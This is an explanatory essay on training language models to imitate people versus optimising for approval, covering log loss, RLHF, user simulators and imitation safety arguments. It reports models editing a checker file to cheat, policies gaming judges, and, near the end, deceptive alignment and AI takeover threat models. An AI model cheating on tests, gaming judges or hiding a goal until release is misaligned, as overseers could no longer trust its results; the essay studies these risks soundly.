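
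The resulting scores give some indication of what people like. When 982 people ranked new responses, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. More participants or a better judge might raise that figure, but neither would settle whether a response about Senegal ought to discuss religion.

The same is true of a letter of condolence. If the rubric requires a solemn letter, a good judge will enforce that consistently, and the model will stop including funny stories about the colleague's father. Some readers would have liked those stories best. The rubric is not evidence that they were wrong, because whoever wrote it chose a different kind of letter.

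## Imitation as a target

Someone writing a rubric for condolence letters has to decide whether a funny story is welcome, but training a model by imitation doesn't require that decision. If one in ten of the letters people write contains a funny story, about one in ten of the model's letters should too.

The target in imitation is the distribution of people's replies, so it includes their inconsistency. Suppose someone replies to a message with A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, for no discoverable reason. An imitator that always replied A would be inaccurate, even though A is the person's usual reply.

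### The log loss

Imitation learning needs a measure on which the model does best when its probabilities are right. Counting matches doesn't work, because it can favor a model that always gives the most common reply. If a person replies A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model gets a point for each match, always replying A would average 0.6 points, while replying in the right proportions would average only 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²).

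Developers use the *log loss* instead. If the model gave probability q to the reply that the person went on to give, the loss is −log q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The table shows the loss for four predictions about the person who replies A 60 per cent of the time:

| Predicted chances of A and B | Loss when the reply is A | Loss when the reply is B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
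| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60/40 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 80/20 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.778 |
| 99/1 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.848 |

The 99/1 prediction has a slightly lower loss when the reply is A but a much higher loss when the reply is B. A model that gave B zero probability would have an infinite average loss.

To see why the true probabilities always win, let p be the person's real chance of replying A and q the model's prediction. The average loss is

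L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and its slope is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at exactly q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar proof, and *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sums up the idea for forecasters as "honesty is the best policy".

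The same holds for any number of possible replies. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the average loss into two parts:

average log loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

Here p is the distribution of human replies and H(p) is its entropy, which training can't change. For the 60/40 replies, H(p) is 0.673 nats. The KL divergence is the extra loss from the model's own errors, which is 1.175 nats for the 99/1 prediction. The loss on a long reply is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so training a model to predict the next token already minimises the loss on whole replies.

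### The same split as a reward

Suppose that A and B are two responses from a model, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model then gives A a reward log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, higher than B's. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either response, training with a KL penalty of weight λ = 1 makes it write A 60 per cent of the time, and λ = 0.1 raises that to 98 per cent. Without the penalty, every increase in A's probability raises the average reward, so the policy ends up writing only A.

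Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that unpenalised training would do the same with a vote of 51 to 49. They use the term *preference collapse* for cases where the minority's preference practically disappears, which can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

Setting λ to 1 reproduces the vote only if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. Training raises a model that writes A 90 per cent of the time to 93 per cent, and one that writes A 10 per cent of the time to only 14 per cent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it.

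Xiao and colleagues tried to remove the starting model's influence by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The exact solution is then π ∝ exp(r), which gives 60/40 from any starting point. But it also gives some probability to each of the many meaningless strings of tokens. If a billion such strings each scored 15 points less than A, together they would be about 300 times as likely as A. One small model trained this way produced nonsense. The researchers then applied the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

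### RLHF as imitation of choices

Since λ = 1 can reproduce the raters' split, RLHF and imitation look closely related. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, derive a formal link in three steps:

1. Write the policy as π_r(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)), which is the exact solution of RLHF with λ = 1. Train it to imitate the responses that annotators chose. Leaving out a constant, the log loss for a chosen response y⁺ is −r(y⁺) + log Σ π_base(y) exp(r(y)), where the sum runs over every possible response.
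2. That sum is far too long to compute. Replace it with the two responses the annotator saw, each with a weight of one half. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))), minus a constant. This is the usual loss for training a reward model.
3. Train the policy against this reward with λ = 1. The best policy is π_r, the imitator from the first step.

So fitting a reward model and then running RLHF amounts to imitating the chosen responses if the approximation in the second step holds. That approximation treats the starting model as equally likely to write either response. Suppose the model instead writes A 90 per cent of the time, and annotators, who see only pairs with one A and one B, choose A 60 per cent of the time. An exact imitator of the chosen responses would write A 60 per cent of the time, while a model trained using RLHF with λ = 1 would write it 93 per cent of the time.

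The link can also fail when the starting model is equally likely to write each response. Suppose there are three responses. A is preferred to B by 80 per cent of raters and to C by 80 per cent, while B and C tie. If annotators see each pair equally often, 53 per cent of the chosen responses are A, but RLHF with λ = 1 produces a model that writes A 67 per cent of the time. A smaller λ widens the gap. The link also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which may not describe people's choices.

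Imitation and RLHF also differ in the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. Imitation minimises KL(p ‖ π), which averages over what people do, and RLHF minimises a divergence that averages over what the policy does. If the policy writes only A when the target is 60/40, the first divergence is infinite and the second is 0.51 nats. If the policy instead matches the target 90 per cent of the time and otherwise writes things that nobody would write, the first is 0.105 nats and the second is infinite. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, use this difference to explain why models trained by imitation tend to cover everything in the data. Models trained with the other divergence tend to concentrate on a few likely responses. A model that could match its target perfectly would reach the same policy with either divergence,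 but real models can't match it perfectly.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a second equivalence in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. RLHF produces the same policy as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons if reward models and policies can express the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum. A reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any, yet RLHF tends to work better in practice. In experiments on summarising text, Swamy and colleagues found most support for the explanation that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one, so the reward model narrows the search for a good policy.

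### What people write and what they choose

Both equivalences concern people's choices. In the standard method, a model writes the responses and people only choose between them, so a policy that perfectly imitated the chosen responses would still not write like people.

The difference between what people write and what they prefer can be large. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 adults in the UK each wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on three political proposals. An AI model then wrote another paragraph for each opinion, based on the writer's rating of the proposal, notes or full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23 per cent of the time. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63.0 per cent of 4,503 cases, and in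 about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. They found the AI versions clearer and more informative, but also thought the writers sounded more confident and held more extreme opinions. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about such effects did not reliably change their choices.

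If these people asked a model to write as they do, it should produce something like their own paragraphs, which are less clear and express milder opinions than the AI versions. A model trained on their choices would produce something closer to the AI versions. More data would not remove this difference, because people prefer writing that differs from their own.

Whether a text seems human is a separate judgement from whether people prefer it. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared real answers from question-and-answer sites with AI answers that they had revised to explain less. People preferred the AI answers in 67.4 per cent of comparisons but more often judged the real answers to be human-written.

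### Copied mistakes

A model trained to imitate people also learns their mistakes. If 70 per cent of writers who discuss whether we use only a tenth of our brains repeat the myth, the model's log loss is lowest when it repeats the myth 70 per cent of the time. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the term *imitative falsehoods* for false answers that are likely in a model's training text, and warned that larger models could produce more of them because they fit that text more closely.

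The same answer can be a mistake in one task and correct in another. For example, a model answering a question about the brain should not repeat a myth about it, unless its task is to predict what someone who believes the myth would say.

Models also acquire biases less directly. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave two chatbots reports of other people's behaviour that clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. The chatbots still copied the majority. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies when models learn from them.

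According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), models often show human biases in exaggerated form. A model that exaggerates a bias also fails to imitate people accurately. If 60 per cent of people fall for a trick question and a model predicts that 90 per cent will, its average log loss is 0.984 nats, compared with 0.673 if it had predicted 60 per cent. But chatbots have usually gone through preference training as well, so their exaggerated biases don't show that imitation alone is the cause.

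### Doing better than the source

Log loss doesn't reward a model for outperforming the people it imitates. If they find the best chess move 60 per cent of the time, the model's expected loss is lowest when it gives that move a probability of 60 per cent, and higher if it gives 100 per cent. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model that exactly imitates several experts can't outperform the best of them if each expert contributes equally to the data on every question. The model's probability for each answer is the average of theirs, so its expected performance is also the average of theirs.

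Developers can get around this by sampling from the model at a *temperature* τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, nothing changes. At τ = 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes 98/2, the same result as RLHF with λ = 0.1 from an even start. Near zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which works like a majority vote among the people it learned from. The vote removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that most people share.

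Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on chess games between people. A model trained only on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500 when they set the temperature close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500, but one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed its source, which they link to a lack of diversity in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model can also exceed its source by relying on different experts for different questions or by generalising beyond what any single expert knows.

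Sampling at a low temperature improves a model's chess because the model no longer imitates human play exactly. A model that always plays the most popular move can beat a player rated 1,000, but it predicts that player's blunders poorly.

### Small deviations over a long conversation

People's messages show a model how people continue their own conversations. Once the model writes something slightly different from what a person would write, it has to continue from text that its training examples may not cover, and it may drift further from how people write.

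Suppose the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers once it does. On average, it will spend about 5 steps off course in a conversation of 100 steps, and about 19 in one of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course, which matches the known worst-case result that total error grows with the square of the length.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is often too pessimistic. Training with the log loss can limit the growth to linear in the length, without further help from the expert. This requires that the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. They also prove that if the expert acts partly at random, as people do in conversation, growth with the square of the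 length can be unavoidable unless it is possible to recover from mistakes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies models that can't represent their source exactly. Avoiding the extra growth is still possible in principle, but there is a limit to what any efficient training method can achieve.

The problem matters for *user simulators*, models that imitate human users' messages so that developers can test a chatbot without real users. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) express the error in a simulated conversation as a product of the errors at each turn. If a simulator makes every turn of a 20-turn conversation 5 per cent more likely than it should be, the whole conversation is about 2.7 times as likely as it should be.

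Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that past conversations can mislead a simulator, because people's behaviour depended on the chatbot they were talking to. Suppose a shop's old chatbot recommended two products equally often. Customers bought one 80 per cent of the times it was recommended and the other 20 per cent, so half the conversations ended in a sale. Developers label each conversation by whether it ended in a sale, and train a simulator to play a customer who matches a given label. They then test a new chatbot that always recommends the better-selling product. If they assign the labels in the old proportions, only half the simulated customers will buy, although 80 per cent of real ones would. To avoid this, the researchers recommend describing simulated users only by traits they had before the conversation, or updating the description at each turn.

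*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) also found drift when it tested simulators on 500 multi-step tasks. An ordinary simulator failed 137 of them, and half of the failures that a judge recorded were cases of goal drift, such as skipping a step or turning to a fallback too early. A new method reduced the failed tasks to 34. These tests compare a simulator with its instructions rather than with human behaviour. Real users skip steps too, and a faithful simulator would skip them as often.

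### Choosing whom to imitate

The log loss measures how well a model predicts a set of examples that somebody has to choose. For opinion surveys, the choice can be explicit. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trains a model to match the answers of a named group, such as people living in the southern United States. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) does the same for countries, and tests whether the model matches the whole distribution of answers, not just the most common one.

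Even when the population to imitate is clear, different patterns of individual replies can produce the same totals. A 60/40 split between replies A and B could mean that every person replies A 60 per cent of the time, or that 60 per cent of people always reply A and the rest always reply B. A model can't distinguish these cases from isolated replies. To imitate an individual, it needs information about who is writing or what they wrote before.

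A general chatbot has no obvious population to imitate. It could write a condolence letter to a colleague as the average person would, as a close friend of the colleague would, or as a good writer would. Developers usually want the last, so they choose good responses for supervised fine-tuning. Someone therefore has to judge quality before training begins, and people disagree about quality. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with advanced training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared literary passages by people and by AI models. When the models had only been prompted, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers thought the AI's writing was better.

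### Three targets compared

Once someone has chosen whom to imitate, there is a fact about how those people behave. The table compares this target with the other two:

| Question | A checkable answer | What people prefer | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fact about success? | Yes, whether the answer is correct | There is a fact about what people chose, but often none about which response is best | Yes, how often the chosen people give each reply |
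| Can developers measure it on new cases? | Yes, as far as the checker is reliable | They can test predictions of people's choices, but can check the response itself only in part | Yes, by calculating the log loss on replies that the model has not seen |
| What does disagreement do? | It shows that somebody is wrong | It narrows the gap between scores, and strong optimisation can still favour one side almost completely | It becomes part of the target |
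| Can the model surpass its source? | Yes, as long as the checker recognises correct answers | Yes, as long as people recognise better work | Not by exact imitation of its best source |

Checkable tasks can also have many good answers. If a lemma has five valid proofs, each earns a reward of 1. Huang and colleagues show that an ideal training step would keep the relative probabilities of the five unchanged, but random variation in the samples tends to reduce variety over many steps. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also describes models trained with verifiable rewards settling on a single solution. This does little harm if the user needs one proof, but a model trained to imitate people would fail to match the range of their replies if it settled on one.

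Log loss alone doesn't show how closely a model imitates people. A loss of 0.70 nats is nearly perfect if the human replies have an entropy of 0.673 nats, but poor if people almost always give the same reply. Developers rarely know the entropy, because they usually have only one human reply to each message. They can still compare two imitators on the same new replies, because the unknown entropy adds the same amount to both losses. With enough replies, the model with the lower loss is the closer match.

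## Training a model to pass for a person

The log loss is lowest when a model gives each reply as often as people do. But developers of user simulators often train with a reward instead. Many want the simulator to reason about the user before it writes, and conversation logs don't record users' thoughts, so the model has no reasoning to imitate. Reinforcement learning doesn't need recorded reasoning, because a score for the final reply can also train the reasoning that led to it. The simulator then learns to write replies that score well, which may differ from what people write.

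### Rewarding a match

Logs usually contain one real reply to each message, so the simplest reward is 1 if the model's reply matches it and 0 if not. If a person replies A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, this reward averages 0.6 for a model that always replies A and only 0.52 for one that reproduces the real split. Training on it would therefore make even a perfect simulator worse. With λ = 0.1, the simulator would go from replying A 60 per cent of the time to 92 per cent.

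The faithful model loses points whenever it outputs B and the log contains A, even though the person could easily have said B. More data would not help, because 0.52 and 0.6 are already averages over unlimited data.

Partial credit can make the imitation worse. Suppose a friend turns down invitations by saying that they have to work (60 per cent of the time) or that they are tired (40 per cent). A judge might give 0.8 to a reply that mentions both, since it contains the recorded reason and one extra. That reply scores higher on average than either of the friend's real replies, although the friend never gives both reasons together.

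Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found this kind of failure when they trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. Their judge rewarded replies for having the same meaning as the real one and for including all its information. They compared this reward with methods based on the log loss, and asked two people to choose between the model's replies and the real ones:

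| Training | Log loss on real replies | Chosen over the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, without reasoning | 4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | 10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation, without reasoning | 1.72 | 47.25% |
| Imitation, with reasoning | 1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the replies became wordy and too accommodating. The judge was the same small model the researchers were training, so a stronger judge might have been harder to exploit. Still, the 60/40 example shows that log loss can rise even when the judge makes no mistakes.

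In the last row, the model writes some reasoning and then gets a reward equal to the log-probability it assigns to the real reply. Training also raises the probability of that reply directly. Reasoning improved this model but made the judge-trained one worse, so the decline came from the judge's reward rather than from reasoning itself.

### Matching the opinion behind the words

Training can also reward a looser match. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *HUMANLM* that the same person may express disagreement as "bad idea" one day and with sarcasm the next. A model that imitates wording may copy someone's emojis but miss which side they are on.

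Their model, HumanLM, learns to describe the user's state of mind along six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. A judge scores how well each description agrees with the real reply. The judge also scores the model's complete replies, and reinforcement learning raises both scores.

Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six collections of real writing, including news comments, book reviews and business emails. A different judge scored how well its replies captured the key points of the real ones. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 10.4 for reinforcement learning on complete replies alone and 6.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. On average, it beat the best alternative in each collection by 16.3 per cent. The fine-tuned models copied users' tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion.

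In a second test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and then rated replies that three models had written on their behalf. HumanLM's reply got the highest similarity rating 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for the untrained model and 27.9 per cent for the model trained only on complete replies.

These results suggest that HumanLM is better at guessing what a person will say, but a model can guess well and still simulate a person poorly. If someone would disagree with a post on 60 per cent of days and not mind it on the rest, the reward is again highest for a model that always disagrees. Wu and colleagues leave the diversity of simulated users to future work.

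### A discriminator that keeps learning

Another approach is to ask whether a person could have written the reply, rather than whether it matches the one in the log. Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind in 1950, in which a machine passes if an evaluator can't tell its answers from a person's. Reply B should do as well as reply A on such a test, because people give both.

To turn this into a reward, developers can train a second model, called a *discriminator*, alongside the policy. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of replies from people and the policy, and estimates the probability that each came from a person. That probability is the policy's reward for each of its replies. As the policy changes, the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest replies.

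Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, give the formula for an ideal discriminator:

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y))

Here p(y) is how often people give reply y, and π(y) is how often the policy does. Suppose people give reply A 60 per cent of the time and B the rest of the time, while the policy gives A 90 per cent of the time. Then D(A) = 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 and D(B) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. B gets twice the reward because the policy gives it too rarely, so training makes B more common. If the policy overshoots and gives A only 40 per cent of the time, the rewards become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so training makes A more common again. The rewards are equal only when the policy matches the 60/40 split, and the discriminator can then do no better than guess.

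The same holds for any number of replies. With an ideal discriminator, the policy's average reward is

1/2 − 1/4 · Σ (p(y) − π(y))² / (p(y) + π(y))

The sum is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A policy that always outputs A gets 0.375, a 90/10 policy gets 0.44, and one that matches the real split gets 0.5. The reward for matching the log put them in the opposite order.

The discriminator scores one reply at a time, but it can penalise replies the policy overuses because it learned during training how common each reply is among people and in the policy's output. Real discriminators are less reliable than the ideal one, and the policy and discriminator may keep adjusting to each other without settling. Damani and colleagues reduced this instability but did not eliminate it.

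### Correct answers in a human style

Damani and colleagues use a discriminator for tasks where people's work is a good model of style but not always of correctness. When a programmer asks for a bug fix, the fix should pass the tests, and it should also be a small repair like one a colleague would make. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two rewards:

reward = v(x, y) · D

A fix that fails the check (v = 0) gets no reward, no matter how human it looks, so training gives the policy no incentive to copy people's mistakes.

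On a set of Python bugs, VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the edits about as small as people's. Training on the tests alone also produced many correct fixes, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. Fine-tuning on human fixes kept the edits small but did little to improve correctness.

A second task used a deliberately flawed checker. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could edit the file that tested its answers. Training with VARL raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, and the model cheated about 1 per cent of the time. When trained on the flawed test, it cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, with or without a KL penalty. Under VARL, cheating began to spread early in training and then nearly disappeared. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned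 to treat it as a sign of the policy's work. The examples in this task came from another AI model, and a tenth of them involved cheating. A policy that matched them exactly would have cheated at about the same rate, so the discriminator helped partly because it did not make the policy copy them faithfully.

The third task was writing stories, and a judge's preference between the model's story and a human one served as the check. VARL raised the model's win rate from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories. Across 15 features such as genre and pacing, VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix.

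The discriminator read summaries of the stories. When it read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Because the discriminator sees only summaries, the policy is not rewarded for matching anything they leave out.

### A judge that stays the same

Other developers use an existing language model as the judge and leave it unchanged during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, did this in a method they call Turing-RL. The judge reads a user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one real and one from the model. It gives a score s from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the model's reply looks much more like the user's. The reward is

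(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

Wang and colleagues capped the score at 5 because policies in early experiments had learned to look more human to the judge than the real users did.

This judge doesn't see how often the model gives each reply, so it can't penalise overuse. Suppose it rates A as slightly more typical of the user than B. It scores A at 5 when the real reply is B, scores B at 3 when the real reply is A, and gives 4 when the two are the same. A model that reproduces the user's 60/40 split between A and B averages 4, while one that always says A averages 4.4. The cap makes no difference here. If the judge instead rated A and B as equally convincing, every mixture would score the same, so the reward would not stop the model from dropping one of the replies.

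Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on chatbot conversations from PRISM and on Reddit discussions. They first fine-tuned it on real replies, then compared Turing-RL with a reward for similarity like the one used for HumanLM. For each model and collection, people made 600 choices between a real reply and the model's. The table shows how often they took the model's reply for the user's:

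| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

A perfect simulator would average 50 per cent, because its replies and the real ones would come from the same distribution, although Wang and colleagues treat a higher figure as better. Turing-RL's 57 per cent on chat, with a margin of error of 5 points, therefore suggests that its replies differ from real ones in a way that people find convincing. But a result of 50 per cent wouldn't prove a match, since a model could also reach it by always giving a fairly typical reply.

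A language model not used in training rated Turing-RL's replies the most human-like in both collections. It also rated them about as close in content to the real replies as those from models trained for similarity. GPT-5 scored well for similarity on Reddit, probably because its long replies covered more of the users' points, but their length made them look less human.

Wang and colleagues also included a reward based on log-probability in their comparison. It did poorly, contrary to what Gandhi and colleagues had found, but Wang and colleagues left out the part of that method that trains the model directly on real replies. They also generated only one reply per message in their tests, so they couldn't measure whether a model would give a user's less common replies as often as the user does.

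### Users who are hard to help

When developers train or test an AI agent on simulated users, the whole conversation matters. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found the simulated ones wordy, uniformly polite and too quick to supply every detail. Agents completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones.

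In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to be more realistic in this respect. They first trained it to imitate 21.2 million user messages. They then fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they wrote each message, so that it had real reasoning to imitate. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 24 tasks.

One of those tasks rewarded 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as adding requirements late or not answering a clarifying question. A judge scored whether the behaviour appeared (e), whether it came at a plausible moment (p), how natural it was (n) and whether it fitted the scenario (c):

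reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The researchers found these behaviours in real conversations, but did not base how often they trained each one on how often it occurred there. The reward trains the simulator to be difficult in believable ways, but not to match how often real users are difficult.

The 9-billion-parameter version still came closest to real users in how hard it made an agent's tasks. Across levels of difficulty, the agent's success rate with MIMESIS differed from its rate with real users by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. The overall success rate with real users was again 63.6 per cent, so Phan and colleagues may have reused the earlier human results. If those results came from a different agent, part of each gap is due to the difference between agents, not to the simulator.

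MIMESIS did not pass for human in complete conversations. On another benchmark, a judge could tell its simulated conversations from real ones about 89 per cent of the time, only slightly less than the 92 per cent for Claude Opus 5. MIMESIS was still useful for training agents, which scored 29.5 on average with nine unfamiliar simulators, against 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5, though that test included no real users.

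### Measuring the spread

A simulator can produce plausible users and still leave out whole kinds of user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators for this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They gave each simulator the goals that real users had pursued in 5,000 chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each real and simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

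The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence that is zero when two distributions are the same. The first row compares the real users with other real users who had similar goals:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
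| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Every simulator differed from real users much more than real users differed from one another. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed terse users who give orders and produced too many who greet the chatbot and thank it warmly.

The two small models in the table were trained specifically to simulate users, HumanLM with rewards and UserLM-8b by imitating users' messages. HumanLM was closer to real users on coding and UserLM-8b on writing, so the comparison doesn't favour either method overall. UserLM-8b had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

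Simulated users may lack variety partly because developers train the underlying language models to be assistants. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that a small model resembled real users more before that training than after it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes similar evidence that models without assistant training can simulate users as well as assistants can, and with more variety, if developers show them examples of the style.

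Mixing simulators by choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation also helped, reducing the divergence to 0.226. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) instead collects traits from real users and gives each simulated user a sample of them. This brought all the simulators it tested much closer to real users on coding, whereas invented character descriptions left them behaving alike.

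These tests measure variety across many users. They can't show whether a simulator of one person gives each reply as often as that person would, because ordinary logs don't record the same person answering the same message many times.

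## Whether imitating people is safer than seeking their approval

A perfect imitator of people would do only what people do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced AI system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let humanity die out.
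2. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
3. A sufficiently advanced imitator would probably imitate people well.

The same reasoning does not work for a system that maximises approval, because the second premise has no counterpart. Such a system succeeds by getting a high score, which it could do by deceiving people or taking control of whatever produces the scores. It gets better at finding such strategies as it becomes more capable, whereas an imitator becomes more like a person. Cohen and Hutter are mainly worried about very capable systems that plan over long periods. Their argument also doesn't cover a user simulator trained with a reward for seeming human, since fooling the judge counts as success.

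### Unwilling or unable?

Grilo (2024) posted an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, on the Effective Altruism Forum. There, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but called the argument weak. He said nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can't tell from history what people would do if they could. Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power beyond a certain point, and that a good imitator would too. Barnett doubted this and said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without other people's broad consent.

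The argument is more convincing about extinction than about tyranny. Barnett was also fairly confident that most people would not want to cause extinction, though this too is a guess about a situation nobody has been in.

One of Cohen and Hutter's replies depends on the model's lack of ability. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that treats its recent actions as the start of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human author knows how to take over the world, so a model imitating one would not produce a working plan. Barnett thinks imitators are safe mainly because they lack ability, and warns against relying on that in the long run.

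Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want mass death, so safety depends on whom the model imitates. Grilo answered that those people are unlikely to train the most powerful models. But a model that imitates everyone will sometimes imitate such people.

### Copying a planner

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, questions whether an imitator would copy people closely enough to be safe. People make decisions partly by planning, so a good imitator will probably learn to plan, but perhaps in a slightly different way. Suppose someone plans a few weeks ahead and stops once the result is good enough. The imitator might learn to plan without those limits, and it might then seek control over people because control would help it reach almost any goal.

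Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would contradict this version. People take breaks, overlook options and settle for less than the best, so a model that predicted perfect planning would fit the data badly. A model could instead predict human planning in most situations and perfect planning in a few, but that would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. A system able to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from perfect ones.

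This reply is stronger where the examples show people's limits than in situations that offer options no person has had, because past examples may fit limited and unlimited planning equally well. A neural network might also learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, which would make a half-trained model riskier than a finished one. Krueger accepts that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and is unsure how much the problem matters.

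Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly argued that a model able to simulate people's reasoning about means and ends must be able to reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter accept this but distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. To predict a factory manager's next email, a model may have to work out what the manager should do. The model can make this prediction without a goal of its own. If software then sends the email, the software carries out a step in the manager's plan.

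### A hidden goal

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility called *deceptive alignment*. A model trained to imitate people might develop its own goal and predict that training will change that goal unless it writes what people would write. It would then imitate people throughout training and pursue its goal after release. An ordinary imitator could have the same training loss, so the loss would not distinguish the two.

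Cohen and Hutter give two main replies. The first is that the goal-directed part of the model would need a picture of the world in which it runs on a computer on Earth, its output affects how training changes it, and its later output will affect the world. During training, its choices affect only the current prediction, so it could do its job with a much simpler picture.

This reply is less convincing for language models, which read a lot about how developers train them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of o3 that acted on claims about their grader that they had only read in documents. But those versions had gone through reinforcement learning, so they don't show what a model trained only to imitate would do.

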